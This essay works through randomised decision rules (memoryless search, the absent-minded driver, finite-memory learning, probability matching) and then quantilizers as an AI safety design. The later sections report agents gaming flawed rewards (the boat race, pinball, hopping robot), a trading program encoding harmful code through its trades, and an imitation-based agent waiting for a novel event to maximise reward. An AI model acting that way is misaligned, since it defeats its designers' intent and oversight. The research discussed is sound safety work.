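Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and nobody moves it during the search. An agent with one try should look left. An agent that looks left on every try finds the cookie on the first try in 80% of cases and never finds it in the other 20%, so its average number of tries is infinite.

An agent without memory can only use the same probabilities on every try. If it picks the right place with probability π each time, let N be the expected number of tries. The agent always makes one try, and with probability 1 − π it fails and is back where it started. So N = 1 + (1 − π)N, which gives N = 1/π. If the goal is in place i with probability pᵢ and the agent looks there with probability πᵢ, then

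expected tries = Σᵢ pᵢ/πᵢ.

Raising πᵢ by a small amount ε lowers this sum by about ε pᵢ/πᵢ². Under the best policy, pᵢ/πᵢ² must be the same for every place, or the agent could gain by moving some probability from one place to another. So πᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ:

πᵢ = √pᵢ / Σⱼ √pⱼ.

The expected number of tries is then (Σᵢ √pᵢ)². Since √0.8 is twice √0.2, the agent should look in the left jar two thirds of the time.

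| Policy | Expected tries if the cookie is on the left (0.8) | Expected tries if it is on the right (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Left with probability 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| Fair coin | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Left with probability 2/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Left first, then right | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The last policy is fixed and beats all the others, but the agent must remember whether it has already looked on the left, which takes a single bit of memory. The coin helps only because the agent can't learn from its failures.

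The agent must also toss the coin again before each try. If it tossed only once and then always used the same jar, half the time it would search the wrong jar forever. Tossing again each time helps because the expected number of tries isn't linear in the probabilities of choosing each jar, so the argument that a coin flip gains nothing doesn't apply. The square-root rule still minimises an ordinary expectation, using trusted probabilities, but only over the policies that an agent without memory can follow.

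### Why matching the odds wastes effort

Looking left with probability 0.8 is probability matching, since it copies the odds. In the table it does no better than a fair coin, and the same is true with n places. Matching makes each of the n terms pᵢ/πᵢ equal to 1, so the search takes n tries on average, the same as choosing uniformly.

William Press, a computational scientist, found the same result for airport security. In his abstract, quoted in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010), he explains that screening people in proportion to their prior probability of guilt is no more efficient than screening everyone at random, because officers keep screening the same innocent people. The best rule is again to screen people in proportion to the square root of that probability. In the example in Scientific American's *Face Value*, a traveller nine times as likely as average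 to be a terrorist would be screened three times as often.

Suppose that exactly one of 100 travellers is a smuggler. One traveller has a 0.5 probability of being the smuggler, and the other 99 share the remaining probability equally. Matching takes an average of 100 screenings to find the smuggler, and half of them are of the main suspect. The square-root rule takes an average of 60, and only 9% of them are of the main suspect. If officers had a list of the people they had already cleared, they would need an average of 26.

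### When does an agent forget its failures?

Eysenbach and Levine compare the search to a doctor who tries one treatment after another until the patient recovers. But a doctor who has seen a drug fail won't usually prescribe it again. They accept that it is a strong assumption for the agent to ignore its past attempts, but consider it realistic where failing at one task gives no information about what the true task is.

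That defence doesn't fit the jars, where one failure on the left proves that the cookie is on the right. If someone hid the cookie afresh before every try, with the same odds, failures would carry no information. But then the agent should always look left, which takes 1.25 tries on average, compared with 1.67 for the square-root rule. The rule therefore makes sense only if the goal stays put and the agent can't keep track of its search.

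A more realistic example involves several searchers who can't communicate. *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute-Force Attacks* (2018) considers computers that try to guess the same secret. If each computer draws its guesses independently at random, it doesn't have to store a long list of guesses or agree with the others on who tries what.

Because √p equals exp(½ log p), the square-root rule is a softmax policy. An agent will follow it if it receives a reward of ½ log pᵢ for trying place i, plus an entropy bonus of weight 1. Eysenbach and Levine tested this on five-armed bandits, as they did for the adversary, and the agent's policy again converged to the best possible one. The test confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about forgetful agents, because the rewards already encoded the odds and the agent kept a running estimate for all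 five arms.

Eysenbach and Levine also suggest that maximum entropy learning may work well because its policy is optimal for *some* search problem, even if nobody knows which one. But that is true of any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. In the earlier bandit, with rewards of 2 and 1, the softmax policy picks arm 1 with probability 0.73. This is optimal for an agent that believes the goal is behind arm 1 with probability 0.88, but knowing the two rewards doesn't justify that belief.

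### Forgetful drivers

The standard argument against randomising extends to long sequences of choices through a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1950. An agent that tosses coins along the way could instead toss them all beforehand and write down what it will do in every situation. This amounts to drawing a fixed plan at random from a set, and the best plan in the set does at least as well as a random draw. In the jar problem, one such plan is "left, left, right, left", which the agent can follow only if it knows how many tries it has made. Without memory it can follow only two fixed plans, always left and always right, and choosing between them at random, whatever the probabilities, is not equivalent to tossing a coin on every try.

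The best-known example of this is the *absent-minded driver*, introduced in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). In the version in Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023), a tired driver is going home from a concert. The first turning leads to a swamp, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who takes neither ends up at a hotel, worth 1. The two turnings look alike, and the driver won't remember passing the first.

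Always turning yields 0 and never turning yields 1. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between those two plans can't yield more than 1. But suppose the driver turns with probability p at each junction. The expected utility is then

4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver still ends up in the swamp a third of the time and gets home only two times in nine.

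Piccione and Rubinstein claimed that the driver's reasoning changes on the road. Under this plan, the driver reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so a driver arriving at a junction can assign a probability of 3/5 to it being the first. If the driver could now choose a new turning probability for both junctions, the best choice would appear to be 2/3 instead of 1/3, although the driver has learned nothing unexpected.

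In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. A driver at one junction can't decide what to do at the other. If the driver treats the probability of turning at the other junction as fixed at 1/3, turning now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 and driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so there is no reason to abandon the plan. Itzhak Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that such problems can and should be set up so that the same decision never comes up twice on one route, which removes the paradox.

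The two options are equally good at the junction, so a driver who gets there has no strict reason to toss a coin. As with Raiffa's coin, the benefit comes from the plan as a whole. But here the driver doesn't want to back out after the toss, because following the coin is as good as any alternative.

Icard also gives a version of the stop-sign problem in which the driver meets 35 signs. Each has a 0.1 chance of a patrol and a fine of 20, as before, but wear on the car now builds up, so stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through any three, for an expected cost of 27.1, compared with 28.1 for always stopping. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't carry out this plan, but can still do better than always stopping by driving through each sign with probability 0.1, for an expected cost of 27.4.

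The coin replaces a count of earlier stops, and it doesn't have to be truly random. A driver who went through whenever a clock was in the first five seconds of a minute would get much the same result, as long as the patrols didn't follow the same clock.

### Learning with one bit

Every agent receives more information than it can store, so forgetting past actions is not a special weakness. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied an agent with a fixed number of internal states that must keep guessing which hypothesis is correct as it watches a long series of observations.

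In Icard's example, coin 1 lands heads 99% of the time and coin 2 lands heads 90% of the time. The agent watches repeated flips of one coin, which is equally likely to be either, and has two memory states, "coin 1" and "coin 2". Its best fixed rule is to guess coin 1 until the first tail and coin 2 from then on. After 100 flips, this guess is right 68% of the time. But even coin 1 eventually lands tails, so the figure drops to 57% after 200 flips and is barely above chance after 500.

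A random rule avoids getting stuck. The agent moves to "coin 2" on a tail, as before, but on each later head it moves back to "coin 1" with a probability of about 0.03. This rule is right about 77% of the time, however long the flips go on. An agent can approximate the 0.03 probability by tossing five fair coins at once and moving back only if all of them land heads. Tossing one coin five times would require a counter.

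Hellman and Cover calculated the lowest error that any rule can approach in the long run. For two equally likely hypotheses and m states, it is

1 / (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1).

Here γ measures how informative the observations can be. A tail is 10 times as likely from coin 2 as from coin 1, and a head is 1.1 times as likely from coin 1 as from coin 2, so γ is 10 × 1.1 = 11. The lower limit on the error is 23% with two states, 8% with three and 3% with four. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) explains that no rule with the same number of states can beat these limits, and that randomised rules can get arbitrarily close to them.

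A fixed rule can also do well here if it has more states. For example, an agent that guesses coin 1 whenever the last ten flips were all heads is right 78% of the time, but it needs 11 states to track the current run of heads. The random rule does nearly as well with two states, because moving back with a small probability on each head has roughly the same effect as waiting for a long run of heads.

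Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that there is no limit to how much memory randomization can save. For any number of states, even a million, there is a problem in which every fixed rule with that many states does hardly better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right.

A second theorem, published a year later, was much more favourable to fixed rules. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any problem, a fixed rule can beat the best random rule if it has a certain number of extra bits of memory, and that this number stays the same however much memory the random rule has. If the number is 10, a fixed rule with 1,010 bits beats every random rule with 1,000. The two theorems are compatible because the number depends on the problem and is huge for some problems.

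Ten bits hardly matter to a computer with plenty of memory, but they matter a great deal to an agent with only one bit. Hellman also mentions a common objection to random rules, that ordinary computers have no natural source of randomness and would need extra memory to imitate one. *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (2022) describes a later result that errors shrink exponentially with the number of states under both random and fixed rules, but can shrink far more slowly under fixed rules.

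### Does more thought always beat a coin?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in a book published posthumously in 2003, held that any random method has a non-random alternative that "yields better results from the same data, but requires more thinking". Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a similar view. He argues that noise can improve a method only if some step is doing worse than chance, and that anyone who knows which step it is can usually design a better, non-random method. For example, if a lock has 160,000 combinations, trying the same one repeatedly almost certainly fails. Random guessing takes 160,000 tries on average, and working through the combinations in order takes about 80,000. Yudkowsky makes exceptions for adversaries, and for cases where using all one's knowledge would take more computing than it is worth.

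This is right about the lock, and about the jars too if the agent can remember one bit. Icard accepts much of it. Some people randomise because they have no time to work out anything better, like a footballer taking a penalty, and more thought might well lead them to a fixed choice. But no amount of thought will give the designer of the two-state agent a fixed two-state rule that stays above chance. The agent sees the same data under either rule but can't store it. To improve on the random rule, the designer has to give the agent more memory.

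So Jaynes's claim holds if "more thinking" can include more memory, and fails if memory is fixed. Hellman's second theorem supports the first reading, since it guarantees that enough extra memory will make the coin unnecessary. How much the coin achieves without that memory varies widely:

| Problem | Fixed rule, limited memory | Random rule, same memory | Fixed rule, ample memory |
|---|---|---|---|
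| Two jars (average tries) | Infinite | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Absent-minded driver (utility) | 1 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 35 stop signs (cost) | 28.1 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| Two coins, after 500 flips (share correct) | 50% | 77% | Almost 100% |

The coin closes about 70% of the gap for the stop signs but only about 11% for the driver. The driver would gain far more from a note on the dashboard reading "first turning passed".

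Icard reports that most computer scientists expect randomness to make little difference when the limits are looser. They believe that if a random program can reliably solve a problem in *polynomial time* (time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length), a fixed program can too. They expect the same for programs whose memory grows with the logarithm of that length. This doesn't conflict with the two-coin result, because the agent there has the same two states however many flips it sees.

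Icard's last example is a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people visit in a year but can't keep a list. The owner picks a random function that assigns each person a number between 0 and 1, and stores only the smallest number seen so far. Repeat visits don't change that number. With 999 different customers, the smallest number is about 1/1,000 on average, so dividing 1 by it gives a rough estimate. No fixed method with so little memory can give even an approximate answer for every possible sequence of customers.

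Icard treats this as another case of randomness replacing memory, but it differs from the driver and the two coins because the owner randomises only at the start, when picking the function. Someone with probabilities for the possible sequences of customers could therefore choose one good function and do at least as well on average as by picking at random. The random choice is needed only for a guarantee that covers every sequence, including one that suits the function badly.

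Noise can make up for limits other than memory. Suppose a detector fires only when its input exceeds 1.25, but the signal has strength 1. Without noise, it never fires. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5, it fires 31% of the time when the signal is present and 0.6% of the time when it is absent. Icard cites a 1999 experiment in which adding the right amount of electrical noise to the water helped paddlefish detect plankton. If the threshold could be lowered, the noise would not help, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. But the fish can't lower its threshold, just as the two-state agent can't add memory.

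### Probability matching in people and animals

Researchers have reported probability matching in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people. In a typical experiment, one of two lights comes on at random in each round, and the participant guesses which it will be. If the left light comes on 70% of the time, a participant who always guesses left is correct 70% of the time, while one who matches, guessing left in 70% of rounds, is correct only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Eysenbach and Levine cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched while rats almost always chose the likelier option. Older children and adults also match more often than young children.

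Eysenbach and Levine call the root cause of matching an open question, but suggest that it is common because creatures that coped well with uncertainty and adversaries were more likely to survive. The hidden-goal problem gives this idea little support. In the light experiment, every round is a fresh draw, so the participant should always pick the likelier side. Even when the goal stays in one place, the best rule for a forgetful agent is the square-root rule, and matching is no better than choosing uniformly. At most, people might be carrying over a habit that is roughly right for searching to a task where it is wrong.

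Another explanation is that people save effort. Icard describes a theory in which people imagine a few possible outcomes, drawn at random according to their beliefs, and choose whatever does best across them. Someone who imagines a single outcome will guess left 70% of the time, which is exact probability matching. With three imagined outcomes, the figure rises to 78%, and with many it approaches 100%. Experiments fit this pattern, since people choose less randomly when the stakes are higher or they have more time. The square-root rule predicts no effect from stakes, because it depends only on the odds.

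People seem to give unlikely possibilities more attention than their odds justify. In the experiments in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants devoted about 11% of their samples to an outcome with a probability of 1%. The square-root rule would give it between 5% and 9%, depending on the odds of the other four outcomes. But the parallel is loose, because the participants were choosing samples and had no hidden prize to find.

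Ducks need a different explanation. If people throw twice as much bread at one end of a pond as at the other, about twice as many ducks tend to gather there. Each duck then gets the same amount and would gain nothing by moving, so the flock divides in the same ratio as the bread without any duck having to choose at random.

The best evidence for the memory argument comes from a 1993 study by Armando Machado, in which pigeons pecked a left key (L) or a right key (R) and got more food the more evenly their pecks covered all the possible sequences of a given length. For sequences of length one, the best strategy is to alternate, and the pigeons learned it. For length two, it is to repeat LLRR, which contains LL, LR, RR and RL equally often, and they learned that too, with slightly more difficulty. For length three, the shortest perfect pattern is LLLRLRRR, which no pigeon found. Almost all of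 them ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin flips. Random pecking also covers the eight sequences evenly in the long run.

Icard concludes that pigeons use a fixed pattern when they can remember one and randomise when the pattern would take too much memory. The results fit that account well, but LLLRLRRR is also harder to discover than LLRR, as Icard acknowledges. The pigeons might have been able to remember the longer pattern if they had found it.

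## A utility function that leaves out a cost: quantilizers

A designer may know that a utility function leaves out some cost without knowing which actions incur it. The softmax policy is little help here, because its guarantee covers an error that lowers one reward only if the error also raises another. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different random rule, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions that the designer trusts and picks at random from the part with the highest expected utility.

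MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a stock-trading program whose utility function ignores market crashes. A program that maximises this function might crash the market for a slightly higher profit. One that copies human traders will rarely cause a crash, because they rarely do, but it will make no more money than them. A quantilizer is a compromise between the two.

### How a quantilizer chooses

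Let U(a) be the stated utility of action a and C(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The true utility is U(a) − C(a). The designer doesn't know C, but has a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The designer also has reason to think that an action drawn from γ has a low hidden cost on average.

For a number q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer follows three steps:

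1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, it adds up their probabilities under γ until the total reaches q. If an action would push the total above q, it keeps only the part that fits.
3. It draws one of the actions it has kept, after dividing their probabilities by q so that they add up to 1.

Suppose people take the best action 4% of the time and the second-best 10% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps only the top 10% of this distribution, which is the full 4% for the best action and another 6% for the second-best. Dividing by the 10% total, it takes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates γ. As q approaches 0, it approaches maximising utility over the actions that people sometimes take.

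### Why the hidden cost stays limited

Dividing by q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, and so

Σₐ Q(a) C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a) C(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost under the trusted distribution γ. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times that cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer needs to know only the average of C under γ, not which actions carry the cost.

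Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more expected utility under the same limit. Suppose a rule must keep its expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times that of γ, whatever C turns out to be. The whole cost might fall on a single action a, and the rule then stays within the limit only if it takes a with probability at most γ(a)/q. Since a could be any action, every action has such a cap. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility these caps allow, because it takes the best action as often as its cap permits, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

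Always taking the same action usually breaks the limit, because that action then has a probability of 1, which is above its cap unless people already take it with probability q or more. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action typically has probability zero under γ. Carey (2019) points out in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that a fixed choice can then have an unlimited hidden cost. The same is true of rules that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour.

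### A thousand trades

Suppose a program can make any of 1,000 trades, and human traders make each of them equally often. The stated profits are 200, 400, 600 and so on, up to 200,000. One trade would also cause a crash that loses 1,000,000, and the designer doesn't know which. A program that copies human traders makes this trade one time in 1,000, so its expected loss from crashes is 1,000 per trade.

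| Rule | Average stated profit | Largest expected loss from a crash | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy human traders (q = 1) | 100,100 | 1,000 | 99,100 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 190,100 | 10,000 | 180,100 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 199,100 | 100,000 | 99,100 |
| Maximise stated profit | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | −800,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer picks at random, with equal probability, from the 100 most profitable trades. If the harmful trade is one of them, the program makes it with probability 0.01. No other rule has a higher guarantee with these numbers. The 0.01-quantilizer picks from only ten trades, and its guarantee is no better than that of copying people.

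The right value of q depends on the size of the hidden cost, which the designer can only estimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q to optimise harder will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. In the example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the visible profit by 9,000 and the possible expected loss by 90,000.

### Is the randomness necessary?

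A designer who thinks each trade is equally likely to be the harmful one should maximise stated profit. Every rule then has an expected loss of 1,000 from crashes, so the maximiser gets 199,000 on average and the 0.1-quantilizer gets 189,100. A designer who suspects the top few trades should avoid those and always choose the remaining trade with the highest stated profit, so neither designer needs to randomise.

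The quantilizer does better only in its guarantee, which assumes that any trade the program favours could be the harmful one. Any fixed choice could therefore be harmful. Choosing at random protects against this, provided that which trade is harmful doesn't depend on which one is drawn.

Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on average but slow for some starting orders. Shuffling the list first helps if lists tend to arrive in a bad order, but not if every order is equally likely. They argue that reward errors are like lists that tend to arrive in a bad order, because the errors in their examples fall on exactly the states that the agent prefers. This would be very unlikely if errors were scattered at random.

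### Finding a distribution to trust

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, although nobody has checked any particular apple. But the paper also raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how a designer could estimate their expected error.

A poor choice of γ makes the bound useless. If arm 1 of the earlier two-armed bandit is really worth −20 instead of 2, choosing an arm by flipping a fair coin already has an expected hidden cost of 11, and a 0.5-quantilizer based on that coin flip always picks arm 1.

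Human behaviour is a more promising choice, but in practice the designer would probably have to train a model to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this may not be safe. They study limits on KL divergence, a method they describe as closely related to quantilization. In a situation it has never seen, a good imitator's predictions should reflect uncertainty about what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that people would never take. If the model gives such an action a probability of 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it with probability 0.01. The true human probability is zero, so no multiple of it can bound the quantilizer's probability.

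Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. One such explanation is that people will act normally until some event E and then start maximising the agent's reward. If E has never happened, the imitator has no evidence against this. The explanation takes only slightly longer to describe than the ordinary one, so it keeps some probability. An agent can therefore wait for a simple event that has never happened, then follow a policy with nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a modest KL limit. This is possible even if the people in the training data are perfectly safe.

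Quantilizers have a similar weakness. Suppose the extra description takes 10 bits, so the imitator gives the reward-maximising plan a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer that chooses among whole plans could then follow that plan about 1% of the time with q = 0.1, and almost every time with q = 0.001.

More training data helps very slowly. As an agent's history gets longer, simple events that have never happened before become rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

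They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and found that it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. The result was bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, instead of spreading its probability over everything the person might do. In theory this avoids the problem, but they could not test the ideal version because it needs too much computing to run.

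### Many choices in a row

A quantilizer's risk can multiply when it makes several choices. At q = 0.1, each choice is at most 10 times as likely as under γ, so a particular sequence of five choices can be up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely. The total expected cost is still at most 10 times its level under γ if the hidden costs of the five choices add up, but if the cost depends on the whole sequence, the only general bound is 100,000 times that level.

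Quantilizing once over complete sequences restores the bound of 10, but the agent gets less utility. In an example of Taylor's, an agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, and its utility is their sum. The trusted distribution is uniform and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately, both numbers are above 0.875 and the average sum is 1.875. The trusted distribution produces such a pair one time in 64, so any harm specific to these pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent quantilizes over pairs, it picks at random from all pairs with a sum of at least 1.5. The average sum falls to 1.67, but the harm becomes only 8 times as likely.

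Assuming that costs are additive can be dangerous. Taylor imagines a program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the trusted distribution does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as a string of ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the string as code. The trading program could choose trades that encode harmful software. But no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the trusted distribution, so an agent that assumed additive costs would calculate that its hidden cost had at most doubled.

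In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to agents that move through a series of states, under the assumption that each state has its own hidden penalty and the penalties add up over time. The agent compares how often it visits each state with how often a trusted policy does. Let d(s) be the share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, with earlier steps counting for more, and d₀(s) the share for the trusted policy. If R(s) is the stated reward and the trusted policy has an expected hidden penalty of at most η, then the agent's policy guarantees

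Σₛ d(s) R(s) − η × maxₛ [d(s)/d₀(s)].

The agent picks the policy with the highest guarantee. Suppose a warehouse robot's trusted policy spends 2% of its time in the loading bay, and a new policy would spend 30% there, 15 times as much. If the new policy doesn't increase the time spent anywhere else by a larger factor, the robot subtracts 15η from that policy's average reward, because the hidden penalty could all be in the loading bay.

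Kosoy showed that a computer can find the best such policy in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. With a standard discount on later rewards, the policy needs no memory beyond the current state, but unlike an ordinary maximiser's policy, it may have to be random. The harm in the trading example depends on the whole sequence of trades, so Kosoy's method covers that example only if the state includes the record of past trades.

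### Hidden benefits

Taylor's bound assumes that the utility function leaves out only costs. If the function also leaves out benefits, the trusted distribution may look safe because large benefits cancel large costs. A quantilizer could then increase the costs without keeping the benefits. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when everyday actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

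Carey worked out which rule has the best guarantee when the designer knows only that people's average hidden reward is at least −k. The answer depends on the limits of the hidden reward:

| Possible hidden reward of an action | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | A quantilizer |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximising or imitating, depending on the numbers |
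| No limit in either direction | Imitating |

In the top row, a quantilizer guarantees its expected stated utility minus (k/q + c(1 − q)/q). Suppose the harmless trades could each have a hidden benefit of up to 5,000 (c), while human traders still lose 1,000 on average (k) from everything the utility function omits. The harmful trade could then cost nearly 6,000,000. The guarantee for the 0.1-quantilizer drops from 180,100 to 135,100. The designer should raise q to about 0.24, which raises the guarantee to about 156,000.

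A limit on losses can make maximising the better rule. If no trade can have a hidden cost above 10,000, the maximiser guarantees 190,000. The 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 180,100, because each of the top 100 trades might have a hidden cost of 10,000.

If the hidden reward has no limits, any departure from human behaviour removes the guarantee, because the agent must then take some action more often than people do and another less often. An enormous hidden cost on the first action and an enormous hidden benefit on the second would cancel out for people, but for the agent the cost would outweigh the benefit.

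Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games with flawed rewards. The agents that maximised the flawed reward all found ways to exploit it:

- A car that was supposed to reach a finishing line got its reward for being further to the right, and stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward got its reward for leaning forward, and fell over.
- A pinball player got its reward from the score, and trapped the ball between two bumpers where it would keep bouncing.

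The quantilizers learned to imitate only the human games with the highest flawed rewards. They got better true scores than the maximisers in all three games but mostly failed to improve on an agent that imitated every human game. The 0.01-quantilizer did much better than this imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at the other two games. Taylor's guarantee applied only to pinball, because the hidden reward there could never be positive. Carey notes that the agents had only a sample of human games and learned to imitate them imperfectly, so even in pinball the guarantee might not hold exactly.

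### Should the agent discard the very best actions too?

Taylor's assumptions give no reason to remove the top of the ranking as well as the bottom, even though extreme scores may seem the most suspicious. In the trading example, suppose a program skipped the ten most profitable trades and picked among the next 100. Its largest expected loss from a crash would still be 10,000, since the harmful trade could be among those 100, and its average profit would be 2,000 lower.

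Removing the top-ranked actions makes sense if the designer knows more about the errors, for instance that they grow quickly as the stated utility rises. But such knowledge can also remove the reason to randomise. If only the ten most profitable trades could cause a crash, the program should make the eleventh, worth 198,000, every time. A designer who knows exactly how errors are distributed can calculate the best position in the ranking and always choose the action there, though small mistakes about that distribution may change the result a lot.

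### Corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues applied quantilizing to agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. They give the example of a program trained to play a boat-racing game, which learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without ever winning a race. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and in a *corrupt* state the two may differ by any amount.

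They had already shown that no agent can do well if every state may be corrupt, so they assume that at most a fraction f of states are. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common, for example that at least half of the states have a true reward of at least 0.5. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

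At least a share 1 − δ of all states pass this test, and at most a share f are corrupt. The agent therefore picks a corrupt state with probability at most f/(1 − δ), and otherwise gets a true reward of at least δ. Its expected true reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This lower bound on the agent's average reward is highest when δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.97 and the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can have a regret close to 1, because a corrupt state may have the highest observed reward.

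Randomising over actions doesn't give the same protection as randomising over states. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A softmax policy spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. The quantilizing agent picks one of the two states at random, so it goes to the honest one half the time.

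In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantilizing agent could give up about 20% of its observed reward and choose among many ways of winning. They are less optimistic about problems where the agent can't stay in one good state. They define a more general agent for these problems, but its guarantee may be weak and they consider it impractical to build. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum for AI researchers, also describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

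They also ran a small test on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal squares, each with a true reward of 0.9, and every empty square had a reward of 0.1. Q-learning is a standard method that maximises the observed reward.

| Average true reward | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
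| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With two or four goals, the quantilizing agents did far better than the others and roughly as well as the theory predicts. Choosing at random, with equal probability, among the goals and the corrupt square should yield 0.60 with two goals and 0.72 with four. With one goal it should yield 0.45, but the agents got much less at the two higher thresholds. All three thresholds allow the same squares, so the simple rule can't explain why the agents' results differed between thresholds.

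Better information can make randomising unnecessary. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can learn about a state's reward without being in it. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether it is good to stand in the shower. If at most m states give false reports, the agent can find a state's true reward by majority vote when more than 2m states report on it. It can also rely on a single report from a state that the designers have made safe from false reports. If every state meets one of these conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward eventually has almost no regret per step.

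### Good enough instead of best

MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. But a satisficer may take any option that meets its threshold. In the trading example, a satisficer with a profit threshold of 180,000 may make any of the top 101 trades, and it could make the harmful one every time.

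A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the work, since that would be an effective way to meet almost any threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if delegating to a maximiser is rare under γ. If people would build one with probability one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so with probability at most one in 100,000.

That reply depends on γ, because if people often use powerful optimising software, imitating them won't make delegation rare. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

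*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) develops another kind of agent that doesn't maximise. The user chooses several quantities to measure and gives the agent an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. For example, the agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score.

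Before each step, the agent works out which expected totals it can still achieve. It then chooses probabilities for its actions and a new aspiration for each possible next state, so that the expected total stays within the original aspiration. If the agent has an accurate model of its environment and the original aspiration is achievable, this procedure is certain to fulfil it. The computing time for preparation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

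Such an agent may need to randomise, but for a different reason from a quantilizer. Suppose it can buy either no fruit or 20 pieces, and its aspiration is an expected total of 10. It can achieve this only by choosing each option with probability one half, so it never ends up with 10 pieces. A user who needs exactly 10 should therefore not express the goal as an expected total.

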